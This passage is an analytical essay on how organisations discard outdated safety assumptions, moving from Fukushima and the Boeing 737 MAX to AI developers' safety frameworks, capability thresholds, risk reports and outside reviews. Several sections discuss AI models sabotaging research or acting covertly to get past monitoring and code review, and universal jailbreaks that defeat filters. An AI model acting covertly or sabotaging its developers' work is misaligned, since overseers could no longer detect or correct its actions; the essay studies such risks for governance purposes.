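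*New product development in turbulent environments* (2007) applied this approach to 197 product-development projects. Teams facing more turbulent markets and technologies reported more unlearning. Teams that unlearned more also improvised more, and teams that improvised more tended to have more successful products. In an earlier study, *Antecedents and consequences of unlearning in new product development teams*, Akgün, Lynn and Byrne had found no direct link between unlearning and a team's performance. Dropping a belief apparently helped only if the team then made good use of the freedom to work differently.

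These results do not settle the dispute, because a measure of changed beliefs and routines would give the same result for theory-change. They also rely on people's reports about their own projects, and a team with a successful product may remember itself as more flexible than it was.

*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) examines orbital rocket launches, whose failures are hard to embellish because almost all of them are public. Madsen and Desai separated each organization's past launches into successes and failures and tested how well each predicted the outcome of later launches. Organizations learned more from failures than from successes, and what they learned from failures faded more slowly. The size of a failure also affected how much they learned from it.

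This supports the idea that failure has effects that success does not. It does not show that the launch organizations discarded any particular belief, since an engineer can fix a valve without changing opinions about anything else. Launches also give unusually clear feedback, because engineers usually know within hours whether a satellite has reached its orbit.

Organizations can forget the lessons of failure even when lives are at stake. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler (2015) followed pharmaceutical companies after serious errors. After an error, a company focused more on safety and its record improved. Over time, it returned its attention to other goals such as innovation, the lessons faded, and the risk grew of another serious error, which would start the cycle again.

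This pattern counts against any theory in which a crisis permanently removes an old belief. The drug makers had learned that their earlier level of caution was too low, but some years later they acted as though they had not. Preventing the old belief from returning may therefore deserve as much work as the original change.

### The wave at Fukushima

When the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) designed the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in the 1960s, the plant's written safety assumption was a maximum tsunami of about 3.1 meters, based on a wave from Chile that had reached a nearby port in 1960. In 2002 TEPCO raised the figure to 5.7 meters using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. The ground around the four oldest reactors was 10 meters above the sea, so both figures seemed to leave a comfortable margin.

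In 2002, a Japanese government panel of earthquake researchers concluded that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where there was no record of one. In 2008, TEPCO's own engineers calculated that the water from such a tsunami could reach 15.7 meters at the plant, more than five meters above the ground on which the reactors stood.

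In June 2008, TEPCO's engineers presented the contrary evidence, an estimated tsunami height of 15.7 meters, to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division. At the end of July, Muto decided that TEPCO would ask the civil engineering society to study the method further and would keep its existing assumption until the society answered. The company gave the estimate to the national regulator on March 7, 2011. The tsunami came four days later and reached roughly the estimated height. It flooded the emergency generators and electrical equipment, and three reactors melted down.

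Muto had some grounds for his request. Seismologists disagreed about whether such an earthquake could occur off Fukushima, and the calculation used an earthquake source from another part of the trench. Japanese courts acquitted Muto and two other executives of criminal negligence, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and one of the others in 2025. But Muto's decision held the two estimates to different standards. The higher estimate could not affect anything until experts agreed on it, while the plant still counted as protected under the lower one, which the same experts no longer agreed on.

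TEPCO could have acted without settling the argument. A seawall would have been expensive and slow to build, but watertight doors and backup power on higher ground would have helped against tsunamis of many sizes. Farther south, the operator of the Tokai Daini plant had been raising the wall around its seawater pumps after the local prefecture published a higher tsunami estimate. The work was unfinished on March 11, and one of the plant's three emergency generators lost its cooling, but the other two kept running and the reactor shut down safely.

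The investigation commission set up by Japan's parliament (2012) called the Fukushima accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and TEPCO. The regulator belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan replaced the regulator with a separate agency in 2012. Rules that took effect the next year require operators to apply new safety standards to old plants, so an operator can no longer keep an outdated assumption just because the plant was built before the standards changed.

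### The pilots Boeing expected

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically if a sensor indicated that it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so a single fault could trigger it in normal flight. Boeing's critical assumption was that pilots would recognize the problem and begin to correct it within four seconds, using a procedure they already knew.

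Years before the 737 MAX carried passengers, Boeing had evidence against its assumption about how quickly pilots would respond. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) reported in its final report on the plane that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the employees who knew about the test were authorized to represent the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) inside Boeing, but the committee found no sign that they had told the agency.

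Industry practice and commercial incentives kept the assumption in place. Designers were accustomed to counting on trained pilots to respond promptly, which was accepted practice, so one slow test could look like an exception. Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from older 737s to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required it. Admitting that pilots needed practice with MCAS would have threatened a central selling point.

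Boeing had also tested an easier emergency than a real crew would face. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that the company had tested how pilots responded to the unwanted nose-down movement by itself. A failed sensor would also set off a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude, and the crew would have to work out which problem to deal with first.

On October 29, 2018, a MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA ordered airlines to remind their pilots of the correct procedure, and Boeing began to redesign the software. The planes kept flying. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency relied on the reminder to reduce that risk until the redesign was ready. This made sense only if informed pilots would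 respond quickly and correctly, an assumption the crash had called into question.

An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people. Its pilots had switched off the electric controls for the tail, as the procedure required, but at that speed they could not move the tail back by hand. They turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down. China grounded its MAX fleet the next day. The FAA did the same on March 13, after satellite data showed similarities between the two flights.

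The Boeing 737 MAX did not return to service in the United States until the FAA approved it in November 2020. The new flight-control software compares two sensors, acts only once for each event and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it. The FAA also required pilots to train in a simulator.

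## Who can change a safety framework, and what must be recorded

At TEPCO, one executive could keep the lower tsunami estimate in use by asking for more study, and he did not have to tell the public why. AI developers have rules about who may change a safety framework and what the company must publish afterward. These rules differ a good deal between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The differences are easiest to see in how each company handles the question of how well a developer must protect its model weights from its own employees.

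### Employees who might steal the model

Anthropic narrowed this protection in May 2025, when the amended footnote in version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, not just highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons. The company's worry about weapons was that large numbers of people would get access to an unfiltered model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats the filter on almost any question) than through theft. Few employees could have stolen the model anyway. For models that speed up AI research, Anthropic mostly feared sabotage by the AI systems themselves, which requires no theft.

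Under the current rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, would propose such a change. The board would approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can elect some of Anthropic's directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in the changelog.

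The officer also approves decisions to develop or release models, decides what the policy means, and receives reports that someone has broken it. A person with all these jobs is well placed to notice that a rule no longer fits, but may be slow to call it a mistake after relying on it to approve models. Anthropic lets staff take complaints about the officer to a board member, and about once a year it hires an outsider to check whether it followed its main procedures. Neither measure would help much against a bad revision that went through the proper steps, because that would not be a violation.

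Version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, lets the Trust request an outside review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewers, and it requires Anthropic to brief the Trust regularly. The Trust must also approve any risk report that relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models would pose much of the risk anyway. But Anthropic only has to consult the Trust on changes to the policy itself, so the Trust could not directly stop a revision that removed the need for its approval.

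How much the public learns about a revision varies. In its changelog, Anthropic explains which threats it had in mind for version 2.2. For version 3.3, it mentions a new threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, and the only reason it gives is that the threshold better tracks the threat of concern. For version 3.0, which replaced the whole policy, the changelog links to a separate post. Anthropic also publishes marked-up copies that show every changed word, but in July 2026 it listed none for versions 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be mostly crossed-out text, but a complete rewrite is also where a reader could most easily miss that a promise was removed.

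Outsiders have influenced Anthropic's policy after publication. Version 3.0 set a threshold for AI that doubles the rate of progress, and readers pointed out that this could mean progress in AI or researchers' productivity. About five weeks later, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI. In July it revised the threshold again to address a harder case, in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down by as much, so overall progress stays steady. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, explained its reasoning in the changelog, and admitted that the threshold had been difficult to define.

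OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains the company's own standards, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The second document lists protections against insiders, including staff screening and monitoring for unusual activity.

Weakening these protections would start with a proposal, which could come from the Safety Advisory Group (an internal group that advises on whether a model is safe enough to release), the head of safety systems or preparedness, the chief of security or compliance, the general counsel, or the executive leadership. The legal department would oversee the process and decide which updates were required. If the change was "material", OpenAI would present it to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. OpenAI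 would publish the change and its justification within 30 days after the update.

OpenAI calls this its "update and approval process" but does not say who approves updates. The two boards receive material updates "for oversight", which could mean a vote or just a briefing. The legal department is supposed to work with relevant people inside the company, presumably including the Safety Advisory Group, but OpenAI does not give the group a veto. These rules apply only to the Governance Framework. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI was rewriting in August, has a shorter rule under which the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation.

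Google strengthened its protection against insiders in April 2026. Version 3.1 of its framework added measures such as dedicated insider-risk teams and background checks for staff with sensitive access. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of GovAI, counts this higher security standard as one of the version's two main changes.

On April 17, 2026, Google announced version 3.1 by adding a short note to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), the blog post that had introduced version 3.0 the previous September. The note introduces the tracked capability levels and mentions that Google has described its risk management in more detail. It does not mention insiders or the higher security standard. People who had read the post in September had little reason to open it again.

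Google has also disclosed little about who makes these decisions. According to the GovAI analysis, the new governance section mentions assigned responsibilities and escalation paths but does not specify who decides what, who can block a release, or what happens when teams disagree. Version 3.1 also merged the misalignment and automated AI research risk categories, and the analysis gives only a presumed reason. If a specialist has to guess the reason soon after the change, Google's own staff may have trouble recovering it in five years.

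Google revises its framework often, and has released new versions at intervals of nine, seven and seven months. Flynn and colleagues expect later versions to draw on new research, outside comments and experience using the framework.

### What the law adds

California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The framework must also describe any criteria that trigger an update. New York's RAISE Act, amended to bring it close to California's law, has nearly the same rule on yearly review and published reasons.

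The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires more of its signatories, which include all three developers. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think one has become inadequate. Those grounds can include a safeguard that is becoming less effective, or a serious incident or near miss, even one involving another company's similar model. Each update needs a changelog that explains what changed and why. The company must also give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of each update within five business days of confirming it.

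Under a rule like this, TEPCO's higher tsunami estimate would have been grounds for an immediate reassessment. Its managers could still have decided that the lower figure was adequate, but they would have had to do the reassessment first instead of postponing it.

These duties may not cover a company's voluntary safety policy, even when that is its most important safety document. OpenAI designates the Governance Framework as its framework under California's law. Anthropic also handles some legal requirements in separate documents, because it wants its main policy to focus on the worst risks. A company with two documents might be able to change the voluntary one without being legally required to explain the change, as long as the legal one stayed accurate. The GovAI analysis describes the separation as unnecessary and tentatively supports Google's apparent decision to keep a single framework.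 Separate documents do have an advantage, since a company may promise more in a policy when a regulator cannot fine it for falling short, but promises that go beyond the law are also the easiest to withdraw quietly.

The newest commitments are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should have controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of these. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and President Trump called it morally binding.

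It originally had no deadlines. After a meeting on December 3, the White House announced that the companies would form their internal teams and hire their auditors by December 31, and would have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They would also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

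The accord concerns whether controls work, and an auditor could confirm that all of a company's controls worked as designed even if the design rested on an outdated belief. But if the audit showed that a filter had performed much worse than the company expected, the auditor would be giving the board committee evidence against an assumption that the auditor had not written.

### What the procedures leave out

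The table compares the procedures on four points that affect whether an organization can discard a belief and remember why.

| | Must the developer name the old assumption? | Must it give evidence? | Can an outsider object before the change takes effect? | What prompts a review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | No, it lists the differences | No | The board consults the Trust | The officer proposes changes as needed |
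| OpenAI's Governance Framework | No, it justifies material changes | No | Two boards receive material changes, but the public has no say | The calendar, and events that the legal department considers |
| Google's framework | No, but California requires a justification | No | Google involves outside parties "as needed" | At least the yearly review that the law requires |
| California's SB 53 | No, it requires a justification | No | No | The calendar |
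| EU Code of Practice | No, it requires an explanation | No | No, the AI Office gets a copy afterward | The calendar and events |

None of the five requires a developer to identify the belief it has abandoned. A company can justify a new rule by describing its advantages, without admitting that it used to believe something false. Readers and employees then cannot tell whether the old belief was wrong, or was still true but had become expensive to act on. A new tester at Tarn who read "we now use laboratory trials," for example, would not learn from it to stop trusting the written exam.

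Anthropic keeps a better record of its safety goals than of its assumptions. When it completes or meaningfully changes a goal, it moves the old wording to a public archive. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a goal, set in February 2026, to become better at finding jailbreaks by January 2027 than all the participants in its bug bounty program combined. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would meet this goal, and it did so in October. Anyone can compare the company's expectation with the result. A similar archive of safety assumptions would show what the company used to believe, how sure it was, and why it changed its view.

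Evidence for a revision is harder to require, because some of it would help attackers if published. Some revisions also respond to an argument, as when Anthropic worked out what it meant by a doubling of progress. A developer could at least state whether it made the change because of test results, further thought or excessive cost, since later readers should give these reasons different weight.

A good argument against letting outsiders object in advance is that an outdated rule stays in force while everyone waits for approval. Anthropic's board once had to approve evaluations before testers could use them, and the company ended this in 2024 because its most accurate tests were changing too often. A slow procedure can strengthen a competency trap, since a tester who needs the board's permission to try a better test will probably keep using the old one. The delay seems easier to justify when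 a company wants to reduce protection. A month's notice before Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders would have done little harm, since the old rule would only have kept the model safer for another month.

Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic, which he leads, has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. If that access includes draft policies, the evaluators could object to a change before it takes effect, but access alone would not let them delay it.

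### Planning for an assumption to fail

A developer can follow all of these procedures and still be surprised when an assumption fails. Assumption-based planning is meant to reduce such surprises. James Dewar and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed the method for the US Army around the end of the Cold War.

Planners first list the assumptions behind a plan. They then look for those that are *load-bearing*, meaning the plan would have to change if they failed, and *vulnerable*, meaning they could plausibly fail while the plan is in use. For each of these, they choose *signposts*, events or measurements that would show the assumption weakening. They also choose *shaping actions* to help keep the assumption true and *hedging actions* to prepare the organization in case it fails.

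Anthropic's rule about sophisticated insiders is a good test case because the company published its reasoning and still promises to maintain the protections the rule was part of.

One load-bearing assumption is that a jailbreak is an easier way to get an unfiltered model than theft. This will stop being true if Anthropic makes its filters much harder to beat while an employee can still copy the weights as easily as before. A suitable signpost would be how long skilled testers need to find a universal jailbreak. Anthropic could decide now to reconsider the insider rule if this time passes 1,000 hours (an invented number). Without such a signpost, the team that improves the filters may never think to tell the team that guards the weights.

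Anthropic also assumed that few employees could steal the model. The signpost for this assumption would be the number of people who could copy the weights without anyone else's approval. In July 2026 Anthropic cited its growth as one reason to show fully unredacted risk reports to fewer staff. The group with access to the weights can stay small while the company grows, but only if someone tracks its size. As a shaping action, Anthropic could require several people to approve each use of the weights, a measure it included in its security plans in 2024.

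A third, less obvious assumption was Anthropic's belief that theft was unlikely to give large numbers of people an unfiltered model. This is reasonable if the thief sells the weights to one buyer, but a thief could also post them online for everyone. The signpost could be such a leak at any major developer. As a hedging action, Anthropic could prepare insider controls like Google's so that it could adopt them in weeks.

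Each signpost also needs someone to watch it and a consequence when it is reached. At TEPCO the old estimate stayed in force by default. A developer could instead make expiry the default. For example, the exclusion of insiders could end 60 days after any signpost was reached, unless the board renewed it and published its reasons. Anyone who wanted to keep the old assumption would then have to argue for it.

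The method cannot find an assumption that nobody thinks to list. The Swedish navy, for example, would probably never have written down that minks do not sound like submarines. Publishing signposts can also help attackers, who would like to know how many hours it takes to break a filter. A developer could publish that such a signpost exists and give the number only to its auditor.

OpenAI already does part of this for individual models. When it accepts a model's remaining risk, it records its justification along with foreseeable conditions that might invalidate it. It could do the same for every rule in its framework and name an employee to check the conditions.

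## Whether tests can show that a model is dangerous

When Anthropic wrote its first safety framework in 2023, it assumed that its staff could describe a dangerous level of ability before any model had it, and that an evaluation would show when a model reached it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind built their frameworks on much the same assumption. The frameworks depended on it because a rule of the form "if a model can do this, we will do that" is useless unless someone can tell whether the model can do this. Anthropic gave up the assumption in stages over the next three years and recorded most of the steps.

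### A margin that nobody could measure

The 2023 policy required tests every three months, and also whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. The policy's sixfold margin meant that a model with six times the effective compute of the tested one should still be below the threshold. This left some room for error if the next test came after a fourfold increase.

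The sixfold margin required Anthropic's testers to predict what a model at six times the scale would do. They could measure only what current models did, so they had relied on observation and rough predictions. In its 2024 compliance review, the company warned that it might later need quantitative predictions. Version 2.0 dropped the margin, and Anthropic explained in the changelog that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the margin should be.

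The weak elicitation acknowledged in the review probably matters more than the review's three-day delay. Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability. Suppose a model solves a laboratory problem on 20% of its attempts. A tester who samples one answer will see it succeed 20% of the time, while someone who samples ten and can recognize a correct one will succeed about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10). Version 2.0 dropped the rule that testers should use 1% of compute for elicitation and instead requires them to match the effort a real attacker would make. The new requirement is closer to what matters but harder for an outsider to check.

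Anthropic's 2023 policy called for stronger safeguards if a model could copy itself and keep itself running without human help. A year later the company concluded that this ability, at the level the policy described, did not justify those safeguards, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would only prompt more testing and preparation. In March 2025 it also dropped its promise to define the tests for each new level of danger before building models at the level below, because dangerous abilities did not appear in neat groups.

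### When nobody could rule the danger out

Under the rules in force in May 2025, Anthropic could release a model in two situations. Either the model was far enough from every threshold, or it had passed one and the company had applied stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, and checked that the model did not need even stronger ones. The rules did not describe the case where it was unclear whether a model had passed a threshold.

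Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could give a beginner serious help with a biological weapon but, unlike with earlier models, it could not clearly rule this out. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards anyway. This was a sensible way to deal with doubt, because a missing filter could contribute to a catastrophe, which is far worse than inconveniencing some biologists with an unnecessary one. The decision also changed the role of the tests, which had been meant to detect danger. A model now got the stronger safeguards unless the tests could show that it was safe.

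By February 2026, quick tests could not show that a model was dangerous either. In its post about version 3.0, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly and easily, so the company could not argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing a written test is weak evidence that a model would help someone in a laboratory, so the company also could not argue strongly that the risk was high. It had supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

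Even an expensive trial can leave it unclear how much a chatbot helps beginners. Suppose 80 beginners try a laboratory task, half of them with a chatbot. Four of the 40 without it succeed, compared with eight of the 40 with it. The chatbot seems to have doubled the success rate from 10% to 20%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +25 percentage points, so the chatbot might be useless or might more than triple the rate. To have a good chance of detecting a true doubling from 10%, the trial would need about 200 people in each group. Participants would also have to work on a harmless substitute task, so it would remain uncertain how far the result applies to a weapon.

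A company can add safeguards whenever tests are unclear only if the safeguards exist and it can afford them. Anthropic found ASL-3 feasible at a reasonable cost. But it had left the higher levels largely undefined, and it quoted a RAND report's judgment that the highest standard of security for model weights is "currently not possible." If crossing a threshold requires safeguards that a company cannot put in place, the company can no longer respond to unclear tests by acting as if its model had crossed the threshold. Uncertainty about the danger also weakened Anthropic's case for asking governments and rival companies to act.

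### Measuring AI that speeds up AI research

The ability to automate AI research is even harder to test for than the ability to help with weapons. Anthropic worries about it because faster progress could bring all the other dangers before anyone has prepared for them. The company has changed its description of the threshold for this ability several times.

| Version | What would count as crossing the threshold |
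|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Two levels: AI that can fully automate entry-level research work, and AI that can dramatically speed up effective scaling |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | AI that compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | The same doubling, measured by the overall capabilities of AI and not by researchers' productivity |
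| 3.4 (July 2026) | Progress at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help, if automation is plausibly a substantial cause; or AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost |

In this threshold, doubling the rate of progress means making two normal years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and training methods become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold (3 × 3). At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Eighteenfold growth, which a reader might get by doubling nine, would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate.

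The same arithmetic shows why version 3.1 separated progress from productivity. Suppose AI tools double the pace at which researchers improve training methods, so that efficiency rises ninefold in a year instead of threefold, while computing power still grows threefold. The total gain is 27-fold, one and a half times the normal rate. To reach 81-fold with the same growth in computing power, researchers would have to make training methods 27 times as efficient, which is three years of normal progress in one. A company's researchers could therefore be twice as productive while its models were well short of the threshold.

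Results also depend on which growth rate counts as normal. Suppose Tarn's effective compute usually grows ninefold a year, but once grew 20-fold a year for a long period because Tarn had hired more people and bought more chips. If it now grows 81-fold in a year, that equals two years of growth at the usual rate but only about 1.5 years at the faster one. Version 3.4 requires doubling against both rates, and the fast period must cover at least three generations of models. This rule helps prevent growth from hiring being mistaken for growth from automation. However, a developer who attributes an earlier speedup to hiring makes the threshold harder to reach, and outsiders can rarely check that explanation.

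### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level research, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like." Anthropic's policy required a written case about the dangers of misaligned behavior only after a model crossed the threshold. Anthropic published one anyway, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than the previous version of Opus.

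Two weeks later, Anthropic argued in its first risk report that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of the company's tests of autonomy were saturated, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. One employee left the question blank, and Anthropic counted that as a no.

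Even if the other 15 all said no, the sample is so small that nearly a fifth of the company's researchers could think otherwise. The opinions could also be wrong. METR objected to the survey's framing and coarse questions, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to questions like these. It also found that the reasoning did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal, and add to the danger, long before it replaced anyone.

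METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the original evidence alone, but the model had been public for a while by the time of the review. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not automate research in any important field, and nobody had reported it doing so. The lack of reports is fairly weak evidence, like the quiet years discussed earlier, but it counts for something because people who had automated a whole field of research would have had good reasons to report it.

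By August the tests were even less useful. According to a news story on Webull, Anthropic wrote in the second risk report that its most concrete task-based evaluations were saturating. The company still believed that AI had not doubled the speed of its research, but it was less confident than before.

The August report also contains two measurements that are hard to reconcile. Both concern Model 2, which was more capable than Anthropic's best public model and which the company had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). On a general capability index, Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead of the public model Mythos 5, a gap that the AI commentator Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress in *Anthropic Risk Report*. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and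 Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, which looks like a much larger step. An older model, Mythos Preview, had scored 54.8% on the same test, so the newer public model appeared to have gone backward. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for research and did not bother with general skills, which would explain its low index score. Even if that guess is right, the apparent size of the step depends largely on the measurement used.

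### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's position changed quickly that autumn, first in its filings for a stock market listing. On October 26 it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared the later versions. On November 2 Anthropic added that it had already failed to notice one in time, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models.

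A day before the last of these filings, Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model. It did not believe the model had met the threshold, though it called this judgment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the current definition lets Anthropic "observe or expect" a doubling. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. In early December 2026, Anthropic was still using the definition in version 3.4, so the threshold for automated AI research counts as met, although the company has not said that any released model meets it.

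METR had reached a similar view by different reasoning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July had been low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from figures in the private version of the August report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, which Anthropic's public wording correctly described as "less than a factor of 2." In the policy's example, a year's progress is usually ninefold. It would be 76-fold with a speedup of 1.97 and 81-fold at the threshold, and no test is precise enough to distinguish the two. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

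METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as summarized in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This broader estimate is very uncertain. Applied to the policy's example, its range runs from a 17-fold increase in a year to a 729-fold one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the same findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted evidence.

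A forecast lets a company act earlier than benchmark scores would. The scores show that progress has sped up only after the research behind them is finished, so a company that waits for them will always act late. The old sixfold margin would also have run out sooner at the new pace. It would last almost ten months at ninefold growth a year but less than five at 81-fold growth, and Anthropic allows up to six months between risk reports. Outsiders cannot rerun a forecast, however, and Anthropic has not stated which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

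The forecast also leaves a gap in the policy. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated research. But the company now considers the threshold met because of its overall pace, without naming a model that crossed it. The next report might therefore require a review, depending on how the Responsible Scaling Officer reads the definition of "highly capable". And since version 3.0 of the policy dropped the earlier promise to pause, crossing the threshold does not by itself stop any work.

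### An argument in place of a score

Anthropic relied more on written arguments as it lost confidence in tests. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) prepared a practice report on the risk that the company's models would act against its intentions, and published it with an internal review and a review by METR. Since February 2026, Anthropic has had to publish a full risk report every three to six months.

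For each threat model, a risk report must set out evidence about what the models can do and how they behave, the safeguards in place and how well they work, and the risk that remains. Anthropic must state whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk, and describe any safeguards that have changed since the last report. Company experts write the draft and other staff criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the argument is good enough.

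Test results still appear in these reports, but people have to weigh them along with other evidence. This suits the biology case well. A model that passes every written test, helps beginners somewhat in an inconclusive trial and has a strong filter may pose little risk, and no single score can express that. The format also lets Anthropic respond to dangers for which nobody has built a test. Anthropic acknowledges a drawback in the policy, which is that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

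An argument can look stronger than it is if several of its parts depend on the same belief. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misaligned models on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Anthropic notes that if this claim is false, many of the others fail too.

Suppose a developer relies on two defenses, monitoring and code review, and there is a 10% chance that its model can act covertly. If it can, it will get past both defenses; otherwise, each fails independently 5% of the time. Each defense then has an overall failure rate of about 14.5%. The chance that both fail is just over 10%, not the 2% found by multiplying their overall failure rates. Almost all the risk comes from the assumption behind both defenses, that the model cannot act covertly, and collecting more evidence about monitoring or code review in ordinary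 use would barely reduce it.

An argument can also rest on a false premise that no reader would think to question. The first risk report took Anthropic's biological filters into account. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models over eleven months with those filters off, and it downgraded its February verdict. An outside reviewer who checked only the reasoning in February could not have caught this.

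### What outside reviewers can see

METR's reviewers have had different access each time. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic cut nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but the company had the right to veto publication or cut any part of the review.

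The investigation of automated research, published two weeks later, went much deeper. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data, and METR had the right to disclose whether the company had used its power to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That worry is reasonable here, since the best evidence that AI speeds up research probably includes details of how Anthropic does it. But the public can't see most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions.

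Reviews can also arrive too late. The August report described Anthropic's models as of July 15, and METR published its review of the section on automated research almost four months later, on November 5. Within days, Anthropic had released a newer model and declared the threshold met. The laboratory trials in biology had the same problem. When a full outside review is mandatory, Anthropic's policy asks for public comments within 30 days. That deadline would help, although a month is short for work of this depth.

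Despite these limits, METR could correct errors in the written argument, such as the miscounted survey answer, which it could not have done with only a statement that the model had passed its tests.

### Google DeepMind's earlier alarm

To deal with this uncertainty, Google DeepMind's 2024 framework uses early-warning evaluations, which should flag a model before it reaches a "critical capability level," the company's term for a capability threshold. Google initially aimed to run them after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. A model that reaches the alert score is not necessarily dangerous, but staff should then examine it more closely and prepare safeguards.

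In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert level for help with cyberattacks. Google judged that the model had not reached the critical level but that a successor might do so within months. Later that year Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In April 2026 Google added tracked capability levels, which give it another, lower tier to watch.

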